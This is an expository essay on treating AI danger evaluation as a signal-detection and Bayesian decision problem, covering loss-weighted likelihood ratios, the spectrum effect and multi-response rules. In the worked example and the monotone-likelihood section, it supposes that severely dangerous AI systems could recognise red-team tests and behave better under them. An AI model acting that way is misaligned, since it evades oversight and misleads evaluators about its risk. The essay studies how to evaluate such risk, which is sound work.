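# Whether judging an AI system dangerous is a binary detection problem

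## The two-hypothesis model and what it assumes

Signal detection theory is a branch of statistics that deals with yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1940s and early 1950s for radar and radio receivers, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or only noise. Psychologists soon used it to study hearing and sight, and it has since spread to medicine, baggage screening and the inspection of aircraft wings. In all these fields, someone sees evidence that either of two conditions could have produced and has to act as if one of them holds.

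Testing an AI system for danger looks like another binary detection problem. Someone must decide whether to release the system or hold it back, using imperfect tests, and both kinds of mistake do harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies detection theory to AI this way, with one hypothesis of acceptable risk and one of elevated risk. It is less obvious that this model fits, because a system can be slightly or very dangerous, dangerous in one way and harmless in another, or dangerous only when certain people use it, and a developer has more options than yes and no. This section starts with the simple model because it is hard to see what these complications change without it.

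### Two states, two responses, four outcomes

The *state* is how dangerous the system really is. In the simple model it has only two values, dangerous and safe, and the judge cannot observe it directly. The judge can either hold the system back or release it, so there are four possible outcomes, whose names come from radar and psychology. Holding back a dangerous system is a *hit*, and releasing one is a *miss*. Holding back a safe system is a *false alarm*, and releasing one is a *correct rejection*, because the judge has correctly rejected the idea that the system is dangerous.

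Each outcome has a loss. In an invented example, holding a system back has a loss of 1 unit whether the system is dangerous or safe, since its users go without it either way. Releasing a dangerous system has a loss of 6.9 units, and releasing a safe one has no loss.

| | Hold back | Release |
|---|---|---|
| System is dangerous | Hit: 1 | Miss: 6.9 |
| System is safe | False alarm: 1 | Correct rejection: 0 |

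The unit of loss is arbitrary. The decision depends on the *net loss* in each state, which is the loss from releasing the system minus the loss from holding it back. For a dangerous system the net loss is 6.9 − 1 = 5.9, which is how much worse a miss is than a hit. For a safe system it is 0 − 1 = −1, so a false alarm is 1 unit worse than releasing the system.

The model also needs a *base rate*, which is the probability that a system is dangerous before anyone has seen the evidence, assumed here to be 10%. Finally, it needs the probability of each test result if the system is dangerous and if it is safe. Safe and dangerous systems usually produce overlapping ranges of results. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates such overlap with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and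 diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Even a skilled doctor cannot remove this ambiguity and can only choose which kind of mistake to make more often.

### The Bayes rule

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 3 means dangerous systems produce this evidence three times as often as safe ones do. A ratio of 1 means both produce it equally often, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

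The rule for using it takes a few lines to derive. Write $D$ for dangerous, $S$ for safe and $e$ for the evidence. After seeing $e$, the judge has a *posterior*, the probabilities of the possible states with the evidence taken into account: $P(D \mid e)$ and $P(S \mid e)$. The *expected loss* of a response is its loss in each state, averaged over the states by these probabilities. Let $m$ be the net loss of a miss and $f$ the net cost of a false alarm. Compared with releasing the system, holding it back saves $m$ if the system is dangerous and wastes $f$ if it is safe. So holding back has the lower expected loss when

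$$m \, P(D \mid e) > f \, P(S \mid e).$$

Bayes' theorem gives $P(D \mid e) = p(e \mid D)\,P(D)/p(e)$, and likewise for $S$. Substituting both, the common term $p(e)$ cancels, and rearranging leaves

$$\frac{p(e \mid D)}{p(e \mid S)} > \frac{f \, P(S)}{m \, P(D)}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is a fixed number that the judge can calculate before the test begins. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same rule from gains instead of losses, and Swets and colleagues credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. The derivation assumes that $m$ and $f$ are both positive, meaning that the right response to each state is better than the wrong one.

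In the invented case, the right-hand side is (1 × 0.9) / (5.9 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.59 = 1.53. The judge should hold the system back when the test result is more than 1.53 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one.

That is not much evidence, because it only has to raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 14.5%. Releasing a system that has probability $p$ of being dangerous carries an expected loss of $6.9p$, and holding it back carries a certain loss of 1, so the two responses break even at $p$ = 1/6.9, or about 14.5%. With no test at all, the judge would release the system, because 10% of 6.9 is only 0.69. A judge who follows the rule will therefore hold back many systems that are probably safe, and under the rule those decisions are correct.

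Kaur's figures show what such evidence might look like. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to elicit harmful output, and AdvBench, a standard red-teaming set, has 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to one in 2,000. If a system gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which is weak evidence of safety. Exactly one harmful answer in the 520 gives a ratio of 1.54. Under the rule above, that is just enough to hold the system back, but a slightly lower estimate of the damage would reverse the decision.

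The same observation can support the opposite conclusion if the hypotheses are different. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer one time in 100 and a safe model one time in 200. In 520 answers, the dangerous model should produce about five harmful ones and the safe model two or three, so seeing exactly one is evidence of safety. A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, so the test result alone doesn't determine it.

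Base rates matter as much as losses. If only 1% of systems were dangerous, the threshold would rise from 1.53 to 16.8. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, show the same effect with a tuberculosis test. They treat a false alarm as a four-hundredth as bad as a miss and vary only the prevalence of the disease. At the prevalence they assume for the United States, 5 cases in 10,000 people, the best cutoff is so strict that the test catches 14% of cases. At the figure for Lusaka province in Zambia, 87 in 10,000, the best cutoff catches 96% of cases but also gives false alarms for 78% of healthy people.

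The harm from a mistake and the base rate often favor different thresholds for acting. In Landy's example of a baggage screener, missing a bomb would be a catastrophe, which is a reason to search bags on slight suspicion, but bombs are so rare that nearly every search will find no bomb. Experiments suggest that people are bad at finding the right balance when one state is much rarer than the other, which is a reason for anyone looking for rare dangerous systems among many safe ones to do the arithmetic explicitly.

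### The ROC curve

A judge who applies the rule repeatedly will have a *hit rate*, the share of dangerous systems held back, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of safe systems held back. Both rates rise as the judge demands less evidence. The *ROC curve*, short for "receiver operating characteristic", plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the amount of evidence demanded changes.

Kaivanto and Steel draw an ROC curve for a test on which healthy people score 0 on average and sick people score 2, with scores in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the doctor treats everyone who scores above −0.5, the hit rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate is 69%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the hit rate to 84% and the false-alarm rate to 16%. At a threshold of 2.5, the false-alarm rate is only about 1%, but the hit rate is 31%.

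Which of these points is best depends on the losses and the base rate. The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff, as Swets and colleagues explain, so in the invented AI case the judge should work at the point where the slope is 1.53. Changing the curve itself would take a better test. A common measure of a test's quality is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a judge using the test would pick out the dangerous system when shown one dangerous and one safe system. The area is 0.5 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.92 for the test just described.

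This separation is very useful in practice because it helps identify why two evaluators disagree about releasing a system, which a verdict of "dangerous" alone doesn't reveal. They may disagree about how good the test is, or they may agree about that but disagree about how bad each kind of error would be or how common dangerous systems are.

### Two lines that are easy to confuse

So far we have assumed that systems are already divided into dangerous and safe. In practice, someone has to decide where to draw that line, and it is different from the decision threshold that the Bayes rule gives.

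The *danger boundary* is the threshold on a system's true state beyond which it counts as dangerous. The *evidence cutoff* is the threshold on the test result, or on the likelihood ratio, beyond which the judge acts as if the system is dangerous. The 1.53 above is an evidence cutoff. The calculation does not define how harmful a system must be to belong among the dangerous 10%.

Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, warn against confusing the line that defines damage with the line that triggers a repair. Their subject is non-destructive evaluation, the search for hidden damage in bridges, pipes and aircraft without taking them apart. For example, an inspector sends ultrasound into a metal plate and measures the strength of the echo. The size at which a flaw counts as critical depends on the metal, while the signal strength that should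 prompt a repair depends on the instrument, the costs and the base rate. In one of their worked examples, a boundary of 0.1 on the true condition puts 3.6% of cases in the damaged class, while the cheapest policy is to repair whenever the signal exceeds 0.016. The two values need not be similar, but engineers sometimes set them equal, which makes the two lines look like one.

Aviation inspection shows how easily a cutoff can be set without considering losses. Experts decide what crack size is critical, and inspectors then set their instruments to catch a crack of that size 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Bismut and Straub report that these percentages are arbitrary, and they argue that a cutoff chosen this way may waste some of the information the test could provide. The Bayes rule would instead start from the costs of repair and failure.

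A regulator who wants more caution about AI could lower either the evidence cutoff or the danger boundary. Lowering the evidence cutoff means holding systems back on weaker evidence of danger, without changing what "dangerous" means. Lowering the danger boundary means counting milder systems as dangerous, even when everyone knows what they can do. If tests were perfect, it would no longer matter where the regulator set the evidence cutoff, but the choice of danger boundary would matter as much as before.

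AI developers' safety policies have a similar binary structure. They typically set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards, so they define the danger boundary by what a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ability is only a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, which are the quantities a Bayes rule would start from. In these policies too, the evidence cutoff is a separate choice from the danger boundary. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its model Astra, weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had it.

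### Five assumptions

Given its inputs, the Bayes rule is the best that a judge can do on average. The inputs, however, take a good deal for granted:

1. *The states within each class are alike.* Every dangerous system costs 6.9 if released, and every one behaves the same way under test. Real classes are mixtures, and 6.9 may be an average over many mildly harmful systems and a few disastrous ones. The mixture affects the test as well as the losses. Bismut and Straub show that a hit rate measured on one batch of flaws is strictly valid only for batches with the same spread of sizes, so a test that does well on blatant cases may do badly on borderline ones.

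2. *There are only two responses.* Doctors already do without this one. After a suspicious mammogram they can order another scan, call the patient back early or take a biopsy, and Swets and colleagues note that such a ladder of actions may need two or three cutoffs at once.

3. *There is one dimension of danger.* A system that is skilled at breaking into computers may be no help at all to someone making a pathogen. The model has room for a single scale from safe to dangerous, with the evidence boiled down to a single number.

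4. *The setting is fixed.* Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, give an example from air traffic control. In the airspace they consider, two aircraft are legally in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In busy airspace, with many planes climbing and descending, a controller may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent, and in level cruise may hardly worry about 6. For AI the setting includes who is using the system and with what tools. It also includes the test itself: Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate belongs to the model, the method of attack and the scoring rule together, and changes when any of them does.

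5. *One party decides, with one set of costs.* Kaivanto and Steel leave it to whoever uses the theory to say what the losses are and which harms to count. But the company that gives up revenue by holding a system back is seldom the only one hurt by a miss. If it counted just half of the 6.9, its evidence cutoff would be 3.67 instead of 1.53, with the same test and the same base rate.

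## When "dangerous" covers many different systems

Dangerous systems usually differ from one another more than the two-hypothesis model allows. A system that writes passable phishing emails and one that can shut down a power grid might both count as dangerous, but a test that nearly always detects the first could miss the second.

Statisticians call a hypothesis *simple* if it contains a single state, which makes one definite prediction about the evidence, and *composite* if it contains many states that make different predictions. *Composite Hypothesis Testing* (Brown, 2011), a lecture slide deck for engineers, gives the example of a receiver that must detect a sine wave in noise. If the engineer knows the wave's strength, frequency and phase, "there is a wave" is a simple hypothesis. If the strength is unknown, the hypothesis is composite because it includes a state for every possible strength,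 and a faint wave would produce very different readings from a strong one.

"Dangerous" is composite in this sense, so there is no single answer to how probable a test result is if the system is dangerous. It depends on which dangerous system. Bayesians get a single number by averaging over the states in the class, giving each state $\theta$ a weight equal to its share of the class:

$$p(e \mid D) = \sum_{\theta \in D} P(\theta \mid D)\, p(e \mid \theta).$$

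If the states form a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. The judge then puts the average into the likelihood ratio, and the resulting posterior probability of danger is exact. The problem arises when the judge combines that probability with an average loss to choose a response.

### Two results that mislead the two-way rule

To show this with the invented example, we can split its dangerous 10% into two kinds. Moderately dangerous systems make up 9.5% of all systems and cause a loss of 2 each if released, while severely dangerous systems make up 0.5% and cause a loss of 100 each. Holding a system back still causes a loss of 1. The average loss from releasing a dangerous system is (0.095 × 2 + 0.005 × 100) / 0.1 = 6.9, the same as before the split. The table adds two possible test results, A and B.

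| State | Share of systems | Loss from releasing | Net loss | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 9.5% | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Severe | 0.5% | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For example, A could be a few clumsy harmful answers in a red-teaming run, and B could be no harmful answers at all. Harmless systems often produce B, moderately dangerous ones rarely do, and severely dangerous ones nearly always do, perhaps because they are capable enough to notice the test. The arithmetic does not depend on this example.

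Suppose a developer tests 10,000 systems, of which 9,000 are harmless, 950 moderate and 50 severe. Result A comes up for 2,375 of them: 1,800 harmless, 570 moderate and 5 severe. Among these, 24% are dangerous, up from 10% before the test. But nearly all of the added danger is moderate, and the severe share has dropped from 0.5% to 0.2%. Releasing all 2,375 systems would have a total loss of 570 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 1,640, or 0.69 per system. This is the same expected loss as before the test, and the judge should still release because holding a system back has a loss of 1.

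The two-way rule leads to the opposite recommendation. The average probability of A across the dangerous class is 0.575. Dividing that by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9, above the evidence cutoff of 1.53.

Result B occurs for 3,600 harmless systems, 95 moderate ones and 45 severe ones. Only 3.7% of these 3,740 systems are dangerous, compared with a base rate of 10%, but they include 45 of the 50 severe systems. Releasing the whole group would cause a loss of 95 × 2 + 45 × 100 = 4,690, or 1.25 per system, so the judge should hold them back. Under the two-way rule, the likelihood ratio is 0.14 / 0.4 = 0.35, so the judge would release them.

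To calculate the loss from these mistakes, suppose the test's only other result is C, which has probability 0.4 for harmless systems, 0.3 for moderate ones and zero for severe ones. The two-way rule correctly releases after C. Over all 10,000 systems, its total loss is 7,635, compared with 5,950 for making the right choice after each result. Releasing everything without running the test would have a loss of 6,900, so a judge who follows the two-way rule would do better not to use the test.

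Moving the evidence cutoff wouldn't help. The likelihood ratio is 2.9 for result A, 0.71 for C and 0.35 for B, so any cutoff low enough to hold back the systems with result B also holds back all the others. The likelihood ratio ranks the results by how probable they make danger, which is the wrong ranking for deciding what to do here.

### Weighting each state by its net loss

With two responses, the right rule is short. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey stated it in a footnote to a paper that is mainly about whether scientists should accept hypotheses at all. For each state, Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, takes the difference in value between the two acts and multiplies it by the probability of that state. The sign of the total determines which act to choose. With $n(\theta)$ for the net loss in state $\theta$, the judge should hold the system back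 when

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid e)\, n(\theta) > 0.$$

The sum is −0.31 for result A and 0.25 for result B, so the rule is to release the system after A and hold it back after B. Applying the rule requires only the net loss in each state and the probability of that state, so no one has to decide whether the system is "dangerous".

The same rule can take the form of a likelihood ratio test. Bayes' theorem replaces each $P(\theta \mid e)$ with $P(\theta)\,p(e \mid \theta)$, up to a common factor that cancels. Moving the negative terms to the other side leaves

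$$\sum_{n(\theta)>0} P(\theta)\,n(\theta)\,p(e \mid \theta) \;>\; \sum_{n(\theta)<0} P(\theta)\,|n(\theta)|\,p(e \mid \theta).$$

Let $M$ be the sum of $P(\theta)\,n(\theta)$ over the states where net loss is positive, and $F$ the sum of $P(\theta)\,|n(\theta)|$ over the states where it is negative. Dividing the left side by $M$ and the right side by $F$ turns each into an average of the probability of the evidence, with each state weighted by its prior probability times the size of its net loss. The ratio of the first average to the second is the *loss-weighted likelihood ratio*, and the judge should hold back when it exceeds $F/M$.

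In the example, $F$ is 0.9 and $M$ is 0.095 × 1 + 0.005 × 99 = 0.59, so the evidence cutoff is still 1.53 and only the ratio changes. Severe systems make up 5% of the dangerous class but now account for 84% of its weight. For result A, the weighted average is 0.18, and dividing by 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.90. For result B, it is 0.77, and dividing by 0.4 gives 1.93. Both decisions are now correct, because A falls below the cutoff and B falls above it.

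Any choice between two responses is equivalent to a test between two hypotheses, however many states there are, which supports the binary model. But the equivalence requires the danger boundary to lie where net loss changes sign, and it makes the "dangerous" hypothesis an artificial mixture in which one severe system counts as much as 99 moderate ones.

Machine learning has a close counterpart in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003), which weights each training example in proportion to the cost of misclassifying it. An ordinary learning algorithm that tries to minimize errors on the weighted data then also minimizes cost on the original data. In the invented example, each severe system would get a weight of 99 and every other system a weight of 1. Among systems with result B, the dangerous ones would weigh 95 + 45 × 99 = 4,550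 and the harmless ones 3,600, so a simple majority by weight would hold back systems with that result. Among systems with result A, the dangerous ones would weigh 1,065 and the harmless ones 1,800, so those systems would not be held back. This works only if the weights are set for individual examples. Giving every dangerous system the average weight of 5.9 would bring back the two-way rule and both of its mistakes.

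The drawback of this repair is that the likelihood ratio now contains value judgments. In the simple model, two evaluators who disagreed about losses could still agree on the likelihood ratio and argue only about the cutoff. Here, that disagreement changes the ratio too. Suppose one evaluator assigns a loss of 10 instead of 100 to releasing a severe system. That evaluator's ratio for result B is 0.89 instead of 1.93, so the same result counts slightly against holding back instead of in favor of it, even though both evaluators agree on everything about the test.

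Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, argue for keeping the probabilities of situations separate from the values of decisions, because people who mix the two make errors such as thinking an event more probable because they would gain a lot from it. A reader could easily make a similar mistake with a loss-weighted ratio of 1.93 by taking it to mean that B nearly doubles the odds of danger, when B cuts them to about a third. It seems safer to treat the loss-weighted ratio as a step in a calculation and to publish the probability of the result in each state (0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 for B), so that readers can put in their own losses.

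### When the plain rule loses nothing

The plain two-way rule is exact if net loss is the same for every state within each class, because the loss weights are then all equal and cancel out. *Composite Hypothesis Testing* (2016), lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, starts with the general Bayes rule, which picks the hypothesis with the lower expected loss given the evidence. The notes reduce this rule to a ratio of averaged probabilities only after assuming that losses are uniform within each class.

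The plain rule is also exact if the evidence doesn't distinguish between states within a class. If moderate and severe systems both produced result A with probability 0.575, their weighted average would be 0.575 whatever the weights.

People often rely on this without noticing. Dyrland and colleagues describe a factory that sorts electronic components by how long they will last. The factory loses 335 units of money when it puts a short-lived component into a device that needs a long-lived one. That figure is an average, because not every such device breaks and not every customer with a broken device asks for a refund. Using the average does no harm as long as the measurements used for sorting don't help predict which devices will break or which customers will ask for refunds. If they did, the factory would be in the same position as the judge with results A and B.

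Both conditions are special cases of a more general one. The two rules differ by the covariance, within each class, between a state's net loss and the probability that the state produces the evidence. The plain rule underweights a result that the worst systems in the dangerous class are most likely to produce, as with B, and overweights one that the milder systems are more likely to produce, as with A. A small covariance often doesn't change the decision, since both rules can still fall on the same side of the cutoff, as they do for result C.

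Neither condition seems safe to assume for AI systems. Dangerous systems probably differ by several orders of magnitude in how much harm they could do, and it would be strange for a test to react identically to all of them.

### Evidence that rises steadily with danger

Much of the simplicity returns if the test reacts to danger in a regular way. Suppose the states lie in order from least to most dangerous and the evidence boils down to a score $T(e)$. The test has *monotone likelihood ratios* if, for any two states $\theta_0 < \theta_1$, the ratio

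$$\frac{p(e \mid \theta_1)}{p(e \mid \theta_0)}$$

never falls as the score rises. In other words, a higher score always favors the more dangerous state, whichever two states the judge compares.

Brown's example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The number of heads in a fixed number of flips has monotone likelihood ratios, because each extra head multiplies the ratio in favor of the coin more likely to land heads by the same factor, which is greater than 1. Counting harmful answers in a red-teaming run is the same problem if the answers are independent and each system has a fixed rate of harmful answers. With Kaur's rates, the factor is about 2, so one harmful answer instead of none roughly doubled the likelihood ratio.

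Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved that under this condition and some conditions on the losses, a judge need only consider rules that set cutoffs on the score. For any other rule, some cutoff rule does at least as well in every state. When there are two responses, the cutoff rule has a single cutoff.

The proof counts sign changes. Net loss is negative for harmless systems and positive for dangerous ones, so it changes sign once along the scale of danger. When the likelihood ratios are monotone, averaging over states can't add sign changes. So as the score rises, the expected net loss also changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, and the evidence cutoff is the score where this happens.

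The losses still affect where the cutoff belongs. In the worked example by Bismut and Straub where repairing above a signal of 0.016 gave the lowest loss, sorting the flaws into just two classes moves the cutoff to 0.017, a small change compared with the reversals with A and B.

Brown gives another result for judges who would rather cap the false-alarm rate than quantify losses. If there are finitely many ordered states and the likelihood ratios are monotone, the best test between the two states on either side of the danger boundary is also the best test between the whole classes. Of all the tests that keep the false-alarm rate for every safe state under the cap, it has the highest hit rate for every dangerous state. The judge doesn't need probabilities for the states within each class. But somebody still has to choose the cap, and it could be as arbitrary as the 90% detection standard in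 aviation.

Results A and B violate the condition because no score can put them in the right order for every pair of severity levels. A is three times as probable from a moderate system as from a harmless one, and B is only a quarter as probable, so A would need the higher score. But B is nine times as probable from a severe system as from a moderate one, and A is only a sixth as probable, so B would need the higher score.

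Brown shows a similar failure when the dangerous states lie on both sides of the safe one. If a quantity should equal some normal value but might be too high or too low, the best test for high values uses a high cutoff and the best test for low values uses a low one, so no single test is best for both.

Whether real AI tests have monotone likelihood ratios is an empirical question. The tests may well have this property for systems that don't try to hide what they can do. They would most obviously lack it if the most capable systems behaved better under test than the mediocre ones, as in the story above.

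### Rules that avoid prior probabilities

So far the judge has needed a prior probability for every state, but nobody may know the priors for rare states well enough. For example, after result B, releasing becomes the right choice if the dangerous share stays at 10% but severe systems are rarer than about 1 in 250, instead of 1 in 200. An evaluator is very unlikely to be able to tell these two base rates apart. Statisticians have developed several rules that don't require priors.

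The *generalized likelihood ratio test* uses only the state in each class that makes the evidence most probable. *The Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test*, lecture slides from Purdue University, describes this as turning a composite problem into a test between two simple hypotheses. For result A, the best-fitting dangerous state is the moderate one, and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. For result B, it is the severe one, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. With a cutoff of 1.53, used here only for comparison, the judge holds systems back after both results.

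That is right for B, because the moderate systems can no longer outweigh the severe ones, but wrong for A, because the test doesn't account for how little is at stake with a moderate system. The test would also treat B the same way if only one in a million systems were severe.

Under the *minimax* rule, the judge finds the largest expected loss that each way of responding to the evidence could have in any state, then picks the way for which that loss is smallest. In the example, this means holding back every system regardless of the test result, which has a loss of exactly 1 in every state. Moderate systems can produce A, B or C, so releasing after any of these results would raise the expected loss for a moderate system above 1.

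Jeffrey calls minimax a policy of extreme pessimism. He cites a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the least favorable prior. In the invented example, every system is certain to be dangerous under one such prior. Jeffrey objects that minimax treats nature as an opponent who knows what each experimenter fears most. He grants that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

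The Bayes rule already accounts for very large losses, so they are not in themselves a reason to use minimax. If releasing a severe system had a loss of 200, a Bayesian with no test would hold back every system. With the test, the same Bayesian would still release systems after A or C, because those results make severe danger improbable enough, and minimax ignores that information.

The table compares the rules over the 10,000 invented systems.

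| Rule | Holds back after | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything, no test | – | 6,900 |
| Plain likelihood ratio | A | 7,635 |
| Loss-weighted likelihood ratio | B | 5,950 |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | A and B | 6,685 |
| Minimax | A, B and C | 10,000 |

The comparison favors the loss-weighted rule because it assumes that the judge's priors and losses are correct. Someone who doubts those numbers could reasonably prefer the generalized test, which in this case provides less benefit but is still better than no test.

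### Error rates depend on the mix of cases

A test's hit rate is usually described as a property of the test, but for a composite class it also depends on the mix of systems in the class. Suppose an evaluator raises the alarm whenever result A appears, which happens for 60% of moderate systems and 10% of severe ones. With the mix in the example, the hit rate is 57.5%. If half the dangerous systems were severe, and the test and the base rate of danger stayed the same, the hit rate would be 35% and the likelihood ratio would drop from 2.9 to 1.75. If more than 80% were severe, the ratio would be below 1, and the alarm would be evidence of safety.

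Bismut and Straub write this out for flaws in materials. Let $x$ be the size of a flaw, $b$ the danger boundary, $f(x)$ the density of flaws of size $x$, and $h(x)$ the probability that such a flaw triggers the alarm. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\int_b^\infty h(x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\int_b^\infty f(x)\,dx}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\int_0^b h(x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\int_0^b f(x)\,dx}.$$

Only $h(x)$ describes the test, but both formulas also depend on the mix of cases $f(x)$ and the boundary $b$. Raising $b$ therefore usually improves the hit rate of an unchanged test, because it removes the borderline cases from the dangerous class.

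They then calculate what happens when engineers calibrate the test on an unrepresentative batch. In their example, most flaws above the boundary in actual use are only slightly above it. If the engineers calibrate on a batch with sizes spread evenly up to five times the boundary, they choose an evidence cutoff of 0.040, more than twice the right value of 0.017, even though the calculation gives them the correct base rate. Large flaws are easy to spot, so a batch with many of them makes the test look better than it is, and the engineers also underestimate the losses from their policy.

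Doctors call this the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who noticed that clinical studies could misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that when a disease comes in degrees, a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate rarely stay fixed as the disease becomes more or less common, because people close to the diagnostic line are the easiest to misclassify. Medical students are taught that only the meaning of a positive result changes. When the researchers simulated a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous measurement and varied the population around it, the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

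The consequences for a single patient can be large. In one of their hypothetical cases, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopedic clinic, and found a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Another study, in the general population, found rates of 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected based on the hospital figures, but a 50% chance based on the general-population figures.

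An AI developer does something like the hospital study when it validates a danger test on models trained to misbehave blatantly and on models that are plainly harmless. The hit rate could be accurate for those models but far too high for the borderline systems the developer has to judge. Reporting a separate hit rate for each grade of danger would avoid much of the problem. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* goes further and argues that the usual definition of a hit rate, the share of people with a disease who test positive, is incomplete until it names a population.

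Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, measured how well pathologists with a microscope could detect the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, using a genetic test as the standard. The same pathologists examined samples from Portugal and Mozambique. They caught 96% of the infections in Portugal (100 out of 104) and 66% in Mozambique (63 out of 95). Among the infections they caught, 5% of the Portuguese ones and 21% of the Mozambican ones were mild. Lunet and colleagues think lighter infections probably explain the difference. The samples are small and the two groups of patients differed in other ways, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

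Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, avoided the problem of comparing different groups by changing the mix of samples within one group. They measured how well each of 856 blood samples from a population study in Germany neutralized the virus, and judged several COVID antibody tests against those measurements. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate values, using a rule fixed in advance and applied only once, and recalculated the hit rates. The hit rates of the main tests rose by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. The new results closely resembled the manufacturers' published figures.

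## More than two verdicts and more than two responses

Releasing a system and holding it back are rarely the only options. A developer can release it to a few trusted users, add filters that block risky requests, monitor what the system does, or wait and run more tests. The Bayes rule extends fairly easily to all of these options, but reducing the evidence to one number becomes harder.

### A table of losses

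The general rule starts from a table that gives the loss $L(a, \theta)$ from each response $a$ in each state $\theta$. After seeing the evidence $e$, the judge chooses the response with the lowest expected loss:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that minimizes } \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid e)\, L(a, \theta).$$

There can be any number of states and any number of responses, and the two numbers don't have to match. With two responses, subtracting one sum from the other gives Jeffrey's rule from the previous section.

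Suppose the developer in the invented example can also release a system with safeguards. They remove 80% of the loss from releasing but add 0.3 units of loss in every state, because they cost money to run and sometimes block honest users.

| Response | Harmless | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Hold back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

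Let $x$ be the expected loss from plain release. The expected loss with safeguards is $0.3 + 0.2x$, which is less than $x$ when $x$ is above 0.375, and less than 1, the loss from holding back, when $x$ is below 3.5. So the judge should choose plain release when $x$ is below 0.375, safeguards when it is between 0.375 and 3.5, and holding back when it is above 3.5.

After result A, $x$ is 0.69, and safeguards bring the expected loss down to 0.44. After result B, $x$ is 1.25, and safeguards bring it down to 0.55. When the judge had only two responses, it released a system after A and held it back after B. Now it uses safeguards after either result. Over the 10,000 systems, the total loss falls from 5,950 to about 3,670.

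Most of that improvement comes from the safeguards. Applying them to every system without testing would give a total loss of 4,380, so the test now reduces the loss by about 710 units, compared with 950 before. Getting the verdict right matters less when there is a good middle option.

The verdict still matters. Suppose the developer has a different test that raises an alarm, result D, with probability 0.1 for harmless systems, 0.3 for moderate ones and 0.95 for severe ones. After D, a system has a 27% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 24% after A. But 3.9% of the systems with result D are severe, compared with 0.2% of those with result A. After D, the expected loss is 4.3 from releasing the system and 1.16 with safeguards, so the judge should hold back.

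| Result | Probability of danger | Expected loss from releasing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 0.69 | Safeguards |
| B | 3.7% | 1.25 | Safeguards |
| C | 7.3% | 0.15 | Release |
| D | 27% | 4.3 | Hold back |

Two cutoffs on the expected loss produce the last column, because the safeguards remove the same fraction of the loss in every state and so the expected loss from every response depends only on $x$. No pair of cutoffs on the probability of danger would produce it, since danger is more probable under C than under B, yet C deserves the milder response.

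### Two likelihood ratios and a triangle

With two states, one likelihood ratio contains everything the evidence can contribute. With three states, the judge needs two ratios, one comparing moderate systems with harmless ones and the other comparing severe systems with harmless ones. Dividing the second by the first gives the comparison between severe and moderate systems, so a third ratio is unnecessary. *Ideal observers and optimal ROC hypersurfaces in N-class classification* (Edwards, Metz and Kupinski, 2004) notes that, in general, $N$ classes need $N - 1$ ratios.

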